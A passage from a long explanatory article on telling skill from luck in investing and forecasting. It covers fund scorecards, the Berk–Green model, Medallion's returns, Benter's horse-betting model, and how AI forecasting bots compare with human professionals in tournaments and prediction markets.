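which reaches 2 after 16 years. By then the manager's clients have roughly 48% more money than they would have had in the benchmark. Checking the returns monthly does not shorten the wait, because 192 months contain the same information about the average as 16 years.

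Even 16 years gives only a 50% chance of passing the test, because luck will push the measured value below 2 as often as above it. The table shows how long managers of different ability need.

| Yearly excess return ÷ standard deviation | Years until expected *t* is 2 | Years for a 98% chance of *t* above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 64 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |

Under Grinold's law, a manager can reach the lower rows by making many more independent bets. Skill can therefore be detected sooner in a fund that trades constantly, such as Medallion, than in one that holds a few shares for years.

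Passing the test is still weak evidence when skill is rare. If 10 managers in 1,000 have the ability in this example and the others have none, about five of the skilled managers and about 23 of the unskilled ones will have passed after 16 years. Fewer than one in five of those who passed would be skilled. Few people manage the same fund for 16 years anyway.

### How funds were doing in 2026

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which calculates the S&P 500 index of large American companies, has published a scorecard of active funds called SPIVA since 2002. *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of active large-company funds trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. The share of these funds trailing the index has been below half in only three of the scorecard's 25 years.

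Results over ten years are worse, as Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, in *SPIVA® Institutional Scorecard*, found for the decade to December 2025.

| Type of American fund | Trailing, first half of 2026 | Trailing over ten years, after fees | Trailing over ten years, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 67% | 86% | 78% |
| Medium-sized companies | 74% | 81% | 63% |
| Small companies | 69% | 76% | 56% |
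| Emerging markets | 38% | 88% | 70% |
| Small companies abroad | 35% | 74% | 62% |

Fees explain only part of the shortfall. Most funds trailed their benchmarks over ten years even before fees, including in markets where active managers supposedly find more opportunities. Funds do sometimes have a good half-year, in America and elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, more than seven in ten funds that invest in large Japanese companies beat their benchmark, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Japan Scorecard* (2026), though most had trailed over longer periods.

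S&P has a commercial interest in these results because it licenses its indices to index funds. Its method also makes active funds look worse, because it counts any fund that closed or merged during the period as having trailed, whatever its returns. Over 20 years, such funds account for most of the underperformance in one large-company category. The research firm Morningstar compares active funds with real index funds, which have costs of their own, and reached much the same conclusion. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* reports Morningstar's finding that only about a quarter of active funds survived and beat their passive rivals over the ten years to June 2026.

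The scorecard's headline figures also count a tiny fund as much as a huge one. Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley object to this in a May 2026 draft and weight each fund by the money in it instead. LeCompte's *Active U.S. Funds Not Quite So Bad?* summarises the draft. In 2025, 82.5% of large-cap core funds trailed the S&P 500, which returned 17.9%. The average fund in the category returned 14.3%, but the average dollar invested in it returned 19.7%, because the biggest funds did best. Most of the money in these funds may well have beaten the index. It was an unusual year, though, with the widest gap between the two averages since 2008.

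In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues tested whether funds' good results last. Of the large-company funds in the top half in 2021, 4.5% stayed there in each of the next four years. Chance alone would have kept 6.25% there, and Ganti and colleagues take this shortfall as evidence that success is mostly luck. But of the funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for the next two years, about twice the 25% expected by chance.

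Of the funds in the top half in 2021, 59% were still there after one year but only 7% after two. Nearly half of the worst quarter of large-company funds over 2020–2022 were in the best quarter over 2023–2025, while only 6% of the best quarter stayed there. Independent luck, as in a series of coin tosses, would have mixed the funds far more evenly. The pattern is probably because many funds hold similar kinds of shares, which go in and out of favour together. These runs and reversals can hide differences in skill or be mistaken for them, so persistence over a few years is a much poorer guide to skill for funds than for online poker players.

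### Can a skilled manager have ordinary returns?

Berk and Green (2004) argued that investors' own behaviour removes the evidence of skill. In their model, as Franzoni explains it, investors learn from past results which managers are good and move their money to the best ones. A larger fund is harder to run well, because its trades move prices more and its best ideas can absorb only so much money. New money therefore keeps arriving until the fund is no better for investors than an index fund.

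Suppose a manager who charges a 1% fee can earn an excess return of 4% before the fee on a very small fund, and that this return falls by one percentage point for every billion dollars under management. Investors keep adding money until the fund reaches $3 billion, where the excess return is 1% before the fee and zero after it. A weaker manager who starts at 2%, with the same fee and the same decline, attracts only $1 billion, where the excess return is also zero after the fee. The two funds have identical returns, but the better manager takes $30 million a year out of the market and the weaker one takes $10 million.

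If this is right, good results can stop even when they came from skill. A poker player's edge per hand does not shrink when other people notice it, so regression to the mean is a fair measure of luck at the table. In a fund, money that flows in after a good year can cause the same regression. When luck makes a manager look better than they are, investors send more money than the manager can invest well, and later returns fall below the benchmark.

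Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, therefore measured skill in dollars:

value added = size of the fund × (return before fees − return on comparable index funds)

"Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry", by Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, estimated that the average fund added about $3.2 million in value a year, and that differences in skill between funds persisted for up to ten years. Investors had also put more money with the managers who added more value, as Berk and Richard Green's model of fund flows predicts.

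The gains behind this average came mainly from large funds, and more than half of the funds had negative estimates. Measuring in dollars does not remove luck. If a $10 billion fund's excess return has a standard deviation of five percentage points, luck alone will add or subtract about $500 million in a typical year. The joint-hypothesis problem also applies to the choice of index funds, since a manager who holds value shares can appear to add value if the comparison does not include them. Fama and French, who used a risk model as their benchmark, found that active funds as a group did no better than the market before costs.

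A more direct objection is that investors do worse than Berk and Green's model predicts. Their returns after fees should match the benchmark's, but Fama and French found that they fell short by roughly the full cost of active management. Money does leave bad funds, though slowly. Ganti and colleagues found that 23% of the worst quarter of American share funds closed or merged within five years, compared with 10% of the best quarter. Many investors evidently stay in funds whose managers have no skill, or too little for the size of the fund.

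Garleanu and Pedersen (2018) expect some funds to beat the market even after fees, because investors must spend time and money to find them. Franzoni cites evidence that large investors, who can best afford the search, earn more than small ones. The SPIVA figures support this only modestly. Accounts for institutions such as pension funds trailed their benchmarks less often than mutual funds did in 17 of 21 categories after fees, but in only 6 of 21 before fees. Lower fees explain that advantage better than skill at choosing managers, though the institutional figures are less reliable because managers report them voluntarily.

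Berk and Green's argument shows that ordinary returns to investors do not prove that a manager has only ordinary skill. It is less convincing for the many funds that trail the market even before fees. A minority of managers probably have real skill and earn more from it than their clients do, but nobody can say with much confidence how large that minority is.

### Unpredictable news and competing investors

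Two limits make it hard to profit from share prices. Suppose a company's shares will be worth $150 if a new drug works and $50 if it does not. Investors think the two outcomes are equally likely, so the price is $100. An analyst who studies the published trials more carefully finds that the chance of success is 60%, which makes the shares worth $110 on average. The expected profit from buying at $100 is therefore $10 a share.

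The analyst's research has removed hardly any of the uncertainty, reducing the standard deviation of the final value from $50 to $49. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about how patients will respond, which nobody can yet know. This is the ε in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. The analyst would need about 96 such bets to have a 98% chance of being ahead, but the profit per bet is still large.

If other analysts read the same trials and buy until the price is $110, their competition removes the whole profit from acting on the 60% forecast. The forecast is still as accurate as before, and the outcome is no easier or harder to predict. To profit again, an analyst has to learn something the others have missed, or learn it before they do.

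Franzoni notes that past prices give almost no help in predicting what a share index will do over the next day, week or month. That could be because news is unpredictable or because traders have already removed any pattern by trading on it, and the price record alone cannot show which. The drift in share prices after earnings announcements is more informative. It was a public pattern that anyone could trade on, and it has shrunk in recent years. Earnings announcements still surprise investors, so the drift has most likely shrunk because more investors now compete to act on those surprises.

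## Funds and bettors that did beat the market

A few investment records are too good for luck to be a plausible explanation, even though competition should leave little profit for any single investor. The best known belongs to the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a firm near New York that the mathematician James Simons founded in 1982. Medallion uses computers to manage thousands of short-term positions at once, some of which profit if a price rises and others if it falls.

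### Medallion's returns

Medallion returned an average of 66.1% a year before fees and 39.2% after fees from 1988 to 2018, according to LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?*, which summarises a 2019 paper by the finance professor Bradford Cornell. The fund had no losing year before fees, and after its first two years its lowest annual return was 31.5%. Cornell calculated that $100 invested at the start of 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million, or 63.3% a year compounded. The same $100 in the US stock market would have grown to $1,910. Even an investor who knew each month whether shares would beat short-term government debt, and held whichever did better, would have ended with $331,288.

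No investor made $398.7 million from $100. The calculation leaves out fees and assumes that all profits were reinvested, but the fund pays most of them out.

Cornell took the yearly returns from Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), according to Whyte's *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (2020). Medallion's audited accounts are not public, and the published figures do not always agree. For 2016, *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (Rekenthaler, 2017) gives a return of 25% after fees, but Whyte writes that the fund reported more than 29% in every year from 2010 to 2018. Using figures from investors and other publications, a Bloomberg reporter separately estimated a return of about 40% a year after fees since 1988, with no loss since 1989, according to Financial Advisor. That average is close to Zuckerman's. Institutional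 Investor gives the same averages as Zuckerman for a longer period, 1988 to 2021, and no good source gives later returns.

Fraud is unlikely to explain Renaissance's profits. Simons said in 2019 that the US Securities and Exchange Commission studied his firm after Bernard Madoff's fraud came to light and found nothing, according to Fortune (2024). We have only his word for that, but a US Senate inquiry also examined how Renaissance had reduced the tax on its trading profits. A firm that invented its profits would have little reason to put such effort into reducing the tax on them.

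### Luck, risk and leverage

Anyone who searches thousands of funds for the best record will find some lucky ones, especially over a single year. Bridgewater's Pure Alpha II returned 34% in 2025, which put it among the year's best hedge funds, but Fortune (2026) notes that it had made less than 3% a year between 2012 and 2024. Over all 14 years, that comes to less than 5% a year.

Selection cannot explain Medallion's returns in the same way. Its yearly returns before fees had a standard deviation of 31.7 percentage points. A fund with the same variation but an average return of zero would make more than 31.5% in about 16% of years. The chance of it doing so in all 29 years from 1990 to 2018 is about one in 10^23, so even among a million such funds, almost certainly none would match Medallion's record.

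Ordinary market risk does not explain the returns either. Cornell found that Medallion tended to rise when the stock market fell, and by about as much. Under standard models, such a fund should earn less than safe government debt, which makes its excess return even larger. The fund gained 56.6% before fees during the dot-com crash and 74.6% during the financial crisis.

Steady profits can also hide a rare but ruinous risk, and Renaissance has had some narrow escapes. Peter Brown, its chief executive, describes two in Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023). In March 2000 the firm had large positions in internet shares and lost heavily three days in a row, and Brown offered to resign. In August 2007, other computer-driven funds sold positions similar to its own and badly distorted prices. Brown wanted to keep the firm's positions or add to them,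 but his colleagues insisted on reducing them, and then prices recovered. Bloomberg reported that Medallion still made more than 50% in the first nine months of that year, while a rival Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 25%. The fund was evidently riskier than its yearly returns suggest, but a hidden risk large enough to justify 66% a year would probably have caused at least one disastrous year in 31.

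Much of the size of the returns came from leverage, the use of borrowed money to take larger positions. According to Institutional Investor, the Senate subcommittee found that Renaissance could borrow $17 for every dollar it invested. Brown told the senators that without leverage the firm's models produced "modest returns with very low volatility".

Leverage multiplies both gains and losses, so it cannot make a strategy with no edge profitable. It also makes small losses dangerous. A fund with $18 of positions for each dollar of its own loses everything if those positions fall by 5.6%. Situational Awareness, a technology fund, lost 67% in July 2026 with leverage that reportedly reached 400%, according to News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026). If that means $4 of positions for each dollar of capital, a 17% fall in their value was enough to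 cause that loss. Medallion could borrow so much for so long only because its results without leverage were unusually steady.

### Data, speed and trading costs

That steadiness must come from some advantage in trading, but outsiders can only guess how much each possible source contributed. Zuckerman credits better data, talented staff and cheap leverage, among other things. Speed probably helped too, since the fund held many positions for only a few seconds. But it has held others for up to two weeks, and trading a fraction of a second faster matters little over that time.

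Campbell Harvey, a finance professor whom Whyte interviewed, suspects that Renaissance is exceptionally good at keeping trading costs low. Brown's account partly supports this. When he arrived in 1993, the firm's share-trading simulator made money but its real trading system consistently lost it. Brown and Robert Mercer, who had both worked on speech recognition and machine translation at IBM, rewrote the whole system. Brown says a firm that gets the details wrong will lose its profits to transaction costs.

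Good ideas also seem to have stayed inside the firm. Harvey points out that staff at most hedge funds change jobs and take ideas with them, while Renaissance's employees have a strong financial reason to stay. Brown says the firm avoids hiring from competitors and works everything out for itself. This would help explain why competition has not removed Medallion's edge. In 2020, Harvey expected rivals to discover the fund's methods eventually.

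### A win rate of 50.75%

Zuckerman reports that Mercer told a friend Medallion was right on 50.75% of its trades. The figure is second-hand and leaves out how large the gains and losses were, but it shows how small an edge could be enough to beat the market.

A bettor who is right 50.75% of the time at even stakes of one dollar has an edge of 1.5 cents per bet and a standard deviation of almost exactly one dollar. By the square-root law, the bettor has a 93% chance of being ahead after 10,000 independent bets. After 1,000,000, the chance of being behind is less than one in 10^50.

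Costs and correlation make a large difference:

| Condition | Ahead after 10,000 bets | Ahead after 1,000,000 bets |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bets, no costs | 93% | practically 100% |
| Costs of one cent per bet | 69% | practically 100% |
| Correlation of 0.0001 between bets | 86% | 93% |
| Both | 64% | 69% |

A cost of one cent removes two-thirds of the edge, but over a million independent bets the remaining edge still outweighs the noise. A cost of 1.5 cents removes the whole edge, and more bets do not help. Correlation between bets does not change the average profit, but with a correlation of only 0.0001 between each pair, a million bets are about as safe as 10,000 independent ones.

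Medallion's trades were clearly not independent. A Senate witness wrote for the Tax Policy Center that the Renaissance funds made more than 100,000 trades a day. If each were an independent bet with an edge of 1.5 cents per dollar, only about one day in a million would end in a loss, yet Renaissance lost money on three consecutive days in March 2000.

The fund's yearly returns suggest how many independent bets it made. Its average return before fees was 2.1 times the standard deviation. A bettor with Mercer's win rate would need about 19,000 independent bets a year to reach that ratio, far fewer than the 26 to 39 million trades a year that the Senate subcommittee counted. The numbers differ partly because a fund may need many trades to build one position, and partly because different positions share the same risks. The estimate is rough, partly because changes in the fund's methods over 31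 years also made its returns vary.

An example shows how an edge this small could produce returns of 66%. If the fund holds each position for one day and a $100 share typically moves by $1 in that time, being right 50.75% of the time earns 1.5 cents per share, or 0.015%. Over 250 trading days, this adds up to 3.75% a year, which fits Brown's description of modest returns. With $18 of positions for each dollar of capital, the return rises to 67.5%. But if the fund paid interest on the whole $17 it had borrowed, each percentage point of interest would reduce its return by 17 percentage points, so the leverage had to be cheap.

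If Mercer's figure is right, Medallion predicts single trades barely better than a coin flip would. A signal that is right 50.75% of the time gives about 0.00016 bits of information about the outcome of an even-money bet, leaving 99.98% of the uncertainty. Calvello (2020), in *The Medallion Fund, Skepticism, and a Failure to Comprehend*, dismisses the claim that markets are too noisy for self-learning AI systems, partly on the grounds that "noise" is a human construct. Medallion made money by placing a huge number of bets that were each almost pure noise, which is good evidence that a noisy market can be very profitable, but not that the noise is an illusion.

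### Why Medallion stays small

Medallion stopped taking new money from outsiders in 1993 and had paid off its remaining outside investors by about 2006. Whyte reports that its assets stayed near $10 billion from 2010 to 2018. If the fund had reinvested all its profits at 29% a year after fees, $10 billion would have grown to about $99 billion over those nine years.

Renaissance's employees thus took most of their profits out of what may be the best investment in the world. The likely reason is limited capacity, the amount of money a strategy can invest before its own trades use up its edge. If an average trade earns 0.015% of the price, an order large enough to move the price against the fund by that much eliminates the profit. A 66% return before fees on $10 billion is about $6.6 billion a year, but it cannot compound if the fund has to stay the same size.

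In Berk and Green's model, described earlier, money flows into a good fund until its returns are ordinary. Renaissance prevented this by closing Medallion to new money, which is why the fund's skill is visible in its percentage returns. The firm's other funds, which it runs for outside investors, have done much worse.

| Period | Medallion | Renaissance Institutional Equities | Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha |
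|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 25% or more, after fees | 21.5% | 10.7% |
| 2018 | 76%, apparently before fees | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| January to July 2026 | not public | 4.5% | 14% |

The figures for 2016 come mainly from Rekenthaler, those for 2018 from Whyte and those for 2026 from News Anyway. The equities fund's results also vary greatly from month to month. *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November* (Taub, 2025) reports that the fund gained 12.65% in November 2025, which left it up only 2.34% for the year. It must therefore have been down about 9% at the end of October. The S&P 500 returned 17.9% over the whole year.

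These funds are an imperfect test of capacity because, according to Brown, Simons asked for a fund with returns like those of the S&P 500 at much lower risk. They still show that Renaissance's talent, data and computers do not produce Medallion's returns in every strategy. The skill seems to be worth far more in short-term trading, which offers many bets but can absorb only a limited amount of money.

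### Betting on horses in Hong Kong

A gambler can face the same limit on a much smaller scale. In pool betting on horse races, the organiser adds up all the bets, keeps a share and divides the rest among those who backed the winner. The odds therefore depend on how the public divides its money. In *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (1994), William Benter described a computer model for betting in Hong Kong and reported significant profits over five years of real use.

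Benter's model first estimates each horse's chance of winning from data such as its past performances. It then combines this estimate with the chance implied by the public odds:

combined chance ∝ (model's chance)^*u* × (public's chance)^*v*

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and the final step scales the results so that the chances of all the horses in a race add up to 1. The weights *u* and *v* come from past races. Including the odds helps because bettors know things that are missing from the data. When the model and the public disagree about a horse, its true chance of winning is often between their two estimates.

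If a model gives one horse in a two-horse race a 60% chance and the public gives it 40%, weighting the two estimates equally gives a combined chance of 50%. If the organiser keeps 17% of the money bet, a winning dollar returns 0.83/0.40, or about $2.08. At a 50% chance, the expected profit is under four cents per dollar, but a bettor who trusted the model alone would expect more than 24 cents and, under Kelly's rule, stake 23% of their capital instead of 3.5%. If the combined chance is correct, repeatedly staking 23% on such races will lose about 2% of capital per bet in the long run.

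Each bet also worsens the odds. If the public has put $1 million into this pool, $400,000 of it on the horse, an extra bet of about $26,000 removes the edge. The most profitable bet is about $12,600, and even a bettor who knew the horse's exact chance of winning could expect to make only about $230 from it.

Benter had far fewer bets available than Medallion, so he needed a larger edge on each. With an edge of just under four cents per dollar at these odds, a bettor needs about 3,100 independent bets for a 98% chance of being ahead. At one bet per race and 800 races a year, that would take nearly four years. Benter could find large edges despite the organiser's share because he was betting against the public, many of whom probably bet for entertainment. Medallion trades in markets full of professionals who are also looking for mistakes.

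### Profit from prediction and profit from liquidity

Benter had to predict winners better than the public. Some trading firms instead earn much of their money by providing liquidity, which means standing ready to buy when others want to sell and to sell when others want to buy. If a share is worth $100, such a firm might offer to buy it at $99.99 and sell it at $100.01. It earns one cent from each customer who trades for a reason unrelated to the share's value, such as needing cash, and it doesn't have to predict where the price will go next.

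The firm still needs to know how many of its customers can predict the price. If a customer buys at $100.01 just before the price rises to $100.10, the firm loses nine cents. It breaks even when one customer in ten knows the price is about to rise, and loses money if more do. Better prediction therefore helps a firm that provides liquidity, mainly in deciding when to change its prices or stay out of the market.

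Medallion probably earns both kinds of profit. A hedge fund consultant told Whyte the fund should be compared with specialist trading firms such as Hudson River Trading, which accounted for 5% of all US stock trading in 2014, rather than with ordinary investment funds. The consultant said such firms need only modest capital, but their edge depends on spending on researchers, computers and data. A 66% return on capital is less surprising for such a business, though Whyte found no comparable firm that had matched Medallion's returns for as long.

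August 2007 also shows how profit from prediction can overlap with profit from providing liquidity. Renaissance's model predicted that prices would recover after other funds' forced sales, but any fund that bought during those sales was also being paid to provide liquidity to sellers who could not wait.

In July 2026, Situational Awareness had to sell most of its shares to repay its lenders, and Citadel, a $71 billion hedge fund firm, bought a portfolio from it at a discount. News Anyway reports that Citadel's equities fund gained 14.2% that month and its main fund 5.9%, while most funds of the same type as the main fund lost money. Citadel has not disclosed how much of these gains came from the purchase. It had to judge what the positions were worth, but it also needed enough spare money to buy them quickly.

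A better forecaster could take more of this business from its rivals, but the total available depends on how much other people need to trade and how urgently.

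## AI systems at forecasting and trading

Benter and Medallion both made fortunes from forecasts only slightly better than everyone else's. A superhuman forecaster could do far better than today's best forecasters only if much of what they miss is predictable. One way to estimate how much is predictable is to compare simple forecasting methods with sophisticated ones. If large betting markets barely beat a one-line formula, there may be little left to predict.

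### What markets add to a simple formula

Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, made this comparison for more than 7,000 NFL games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. They measured accuracy mainly by

root mean squared error = √(average of (forecast − outcome)²)

Their football formula needs only the 58% of games that home teams win and each side's share of wins in its last 16 games:

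chance of a home win = 0.58 + (home side's share − visitors' share) / 2

The film formula uses the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it. The baselines, which are even simpler, give every home team the same chance of winning and every film the same takings.

| Forecast | Error of baseline | Error of simple formula | Error of market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final margin of an NFL game, in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
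| Home win in baseball (1 or 0) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| A film's opening-weekend takings (natural logarithm) | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The market's error was about 3% smaller than the formula's for football and 6% smaller for films. The film market used play money, but gamblers in the Las Vegas football market bet more than $1.1 billion in 2008. Daniel Reeves, one of the researchers, concludes that little may be left to predict. On this view, the simple formulas are already close to the best possible forecast, and the remaining error is irreducible noise.

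The percentages make the market's advantage look smaller than it is. If *p* is the best probability that the available information supports, then

expected squared error = *p*(1 − *p*) + (forecast − *p*)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term. Suppose a team's true chance of winning is 60%. A forecaster who says 60% has a root mean squared error of 0.49, and one who says 50% has an error of 0.50. The difference is only 2%, but at even odds the better forecaster can expect to win 20 cents per dollar bet. In the football data, if the market's probabilities are the best available, the formula's probabilities are typically off by roughly ten percentage points, so a bookmaker who used the formula to set odds would soon lose a lot of money.

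Goel and colleagues accept that small differences can add up for gamblers and high-speed traders. They doubt that a few percentage points would matter much to a company or a government, which makes fewer such decisions and has many other sources of error.

The formula and the market could both lack the same information, just as poker players can share a mistake that doesn't show up in any of their records, so their close agreement doesn't show that the market is near the limit either. Goel and colleagues looked for mistakes in the football market by adding corrections for each team, and the error stayed at 13.3 points. That rules out a simple bias for or against particular teams, but not an advantage from better information.

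### Sport compared with world events

Scott Alexander replied to Reeves in August 2026 in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that sport is a poor guide because leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, for example with salary caps. Goel and colleagues had tested a version of this objection by looking only at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The market's error was still just 2 to 4% smaller than the formula's, although even these teams play under the same salary cap.

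Alexander's better evidence comes from Metaculus, where people forecast mostly political and other world events. He measures accuracy with the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the forecasts. A forecaster who says 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25, and perfect foresight scores 0. The football market improves on 0.25 by about 0.04, while Metaculus's professional forecasters improve on it by about 0.13, about three times as much as the sports data would suggest is possible.

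This shows that world events are easier to predict than football, but it is little guide to how much forecasts could still improve. Some of the questions are nearly certain, such as Alexander's example of whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. If half the questions were near certainties and half were coin tosses, anyone who could tell which were which would improve their score by about 0.125, and no intelligence could do better. The professionals' remaining score of about 0.12 could be due mostly to noise or mostly to ignorance.

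Accuracy also depends on how far ahead a forecast looks. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic. The limit for political events is less clear. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that "superforecasters", the most accurate participants in forecasting tournaments, could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Much of what looked like noise to ordinary forecasters was therefore predictable.

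### Estimates of the best possible forecaster

Alexander tried to put a number on the headroom. He used a scale on which GPT-4 and an average person score 0, professional forecasters 35 and perfect foresight 100. He then made three guesses about how far the best possible AI could get:

- Its lead over the best humans equals the market's lead over the simple formulas in Goel and colleagues' data, which gives a score of 56.
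- Its lead over Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally accurate forecasters, equals that team's lead over other professionals, which gives 65.
- The best human forecasters are as far from the limit as the best human chess players seem to be, which gives 85. Chess programs can now beat top players after giving up more than two pawns, and Alexander rounds the gap to three.

He illustrates the scores with an event that a prediction market puts at 50% and that will in fact happen. On average, the three AIs would put it at 54%, 56% and 62%.

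This would be worth a great deal to a bettor, though Alexander expects readers to find it disappointing. The averages include questions on which the AI moves the wrong way. Suppose it forecasts 64% on half of such questions and 36% on the rest, and that both figures are accurate. Of the events that happen, 64% will have had a forecast of 64% and the others a forecast of 36%, so the average forecast for them is 54%, even though the AI would win 64% of its even-money bets.

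| Score of the best possible AI | Average forecast for events that happen | Even-money bets won | Edge per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 54% | 64% | 28 cents |
| 65 | 56% | 67% | 35 cents |
| 85 | 62% | 74% | 49 cents |

The last two columns assume that the AI's probabilities are accurate, that its forecasts are all equally far from 50%, and that its bets do not move the price. At an edge of 28 cents, a bettor who followed Kelly's rule would double their money about every 17 bets.

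The scores are very rough. Alexander filled in parts of the scale with approximate arithmetic, some of it done by AI, and the scale is logarithmic, so equal steps do not represent equal progress. He took Samotsvety's score of 50 from the team's own published record, though one reviewer thought 40 more realistic. A score of 40 would lower the second guess from 65 to 45. The third guess relies on an analogy with chess, and there is no particular reason to expect humans to be equally far from the limit at both. Alexander says that if AI turns out very different from past improvements in forecasting, the true figure could be completely different. He gives AIs about a 70% chance of far surpassing the best humans.

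### AI systems in forecasting tournaments

On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, told reporters he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat systems from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Like its rivals, it uses a general language model with added instructions and tools for finding evidence.

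A forecasting cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck matters a great deal. The lead was also small about two weeks before the end. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) gave the standings on 20 August as 660.6 points for the leader, an AI called laertes, and 620.6 for the best human.

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison in a series called FutureEval. A team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the score for each question is

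score = 100 × natural logarithm of (bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A negative average means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the results so far.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
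| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The bots had nearly closed the gap with the professionals by spring 2026. Metaculus (2026) had projected in February that AIs could overtake its professionals by mid-2027. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

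A difference of 0.3 points does not show that the two teams are equally good, because the p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The bots' true score could plausibly lie anywhere from about −6.5 to +6. Six points per question is a large edge. If the professionals' probabilities set the odds, a Kelly bettor whose forecasts scored six points better would double their money about every 12 questions.

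The same noise makes the cup's results hard to interpret. The professionals answered 99 questions in the spring season. If they answered a similar number in the summer, the score on one question has a standard deviation of about 32 points. Over fifty questions, two equally good entrants would typically finish more than 200 points apart, so a lead of 40 points is almost no evidence of which is better. That three AIs finished in the top five is stronger evidence that AIs are now among the best entrants, although they may have benefited from the same lucky guesses, since many bots rely on the same few language models.

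ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AIs with superforecasters on questions about figures such as share prices and economic statistics, and on questions from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. It was the first AI to rank above them on the questions from prediction platforms. But the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions, and that estimate becomes less reliable over time.

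Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI that takes its forecasts largely from market prices will change them whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting to news. The company has an interest in the result and says it has made few comparisons with AIs itself. The objection still matters to anyone who wants to make money, because an AI that copies an accurate market can score well on a benchmark without any edge over that market.

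AIs may also be weaker on less familiar kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the institute thought AIs were still behind the best superforecasters on these. The cup also can't test forecasts over several years, because it lasts only four months.

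An AI's speed and low cost may matter more for profit than whether it matches professionals' accuracy. A report from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch can produce one in ten minutes for a few dollars. In one forecasting cup, the AI of another start-up, Preseen, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Under Grinold's law, an AI no more accurate than a professional could earn far more by covering thousands of questions that no professional has time to study.

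### Bets on prediction markets

Some developers already bet their own money on AI forecasts. By September 2026, FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi, a large American prediction market, had gained 6% since June on an initial $100,000. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

Even that return does not quite rule out luck. With fair bets, the chance of multiplying a stake by *k* is at most 1/*k*, whatever the strategy, which is about 1 in 55,000 for this gain. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* says millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket. If a million of them had each repeatedly bet everything at fair odds, up to 18 on average would have matched this gain by luck. Few people bet like that, Kalshi's fees make such a gain harder to achieve, and this winner builds forecasting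 software, so skill is the more likely explanation. It is less clear how much more the method could make, since a stake of $1 million moves prices in a way that $35 does not.

A trial during the 2026 football World Cup shows that AI agents need to bet well as well as forecast well. Stair AI (2026), which sells tools for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents bet on Polymarket for 39 days. The agents placed 24% of their bets against the outcome that their own reasoning most supported. Across 103 matches, 68% of the agents would have ended with more money if they had sized their bets according to their own probabilities. Kelly's formula describes these losses from wrong stakes. The company did not say in its announcement whether the agents made a profit overall.

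One of the trial's measures could help future trials detect skill sooner. It compares the price an agent paid with the market's closing price, just before the result is known. If the match result determines the score, a bet on an even match has a standard deviation of about 50 cents per one-dollar contract. If prices typically move by only 5 cents between the bet and the close, a score based on the closing price has a tenth of the noise and needs about a hundredth as many bets. Like AIVAT in poker, this measure removes luck unrelated to the agent's decision. It works only if closing prices are accurate, and it gives an agent no credit for information that the closing price never reflects.

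### Backtests on shares

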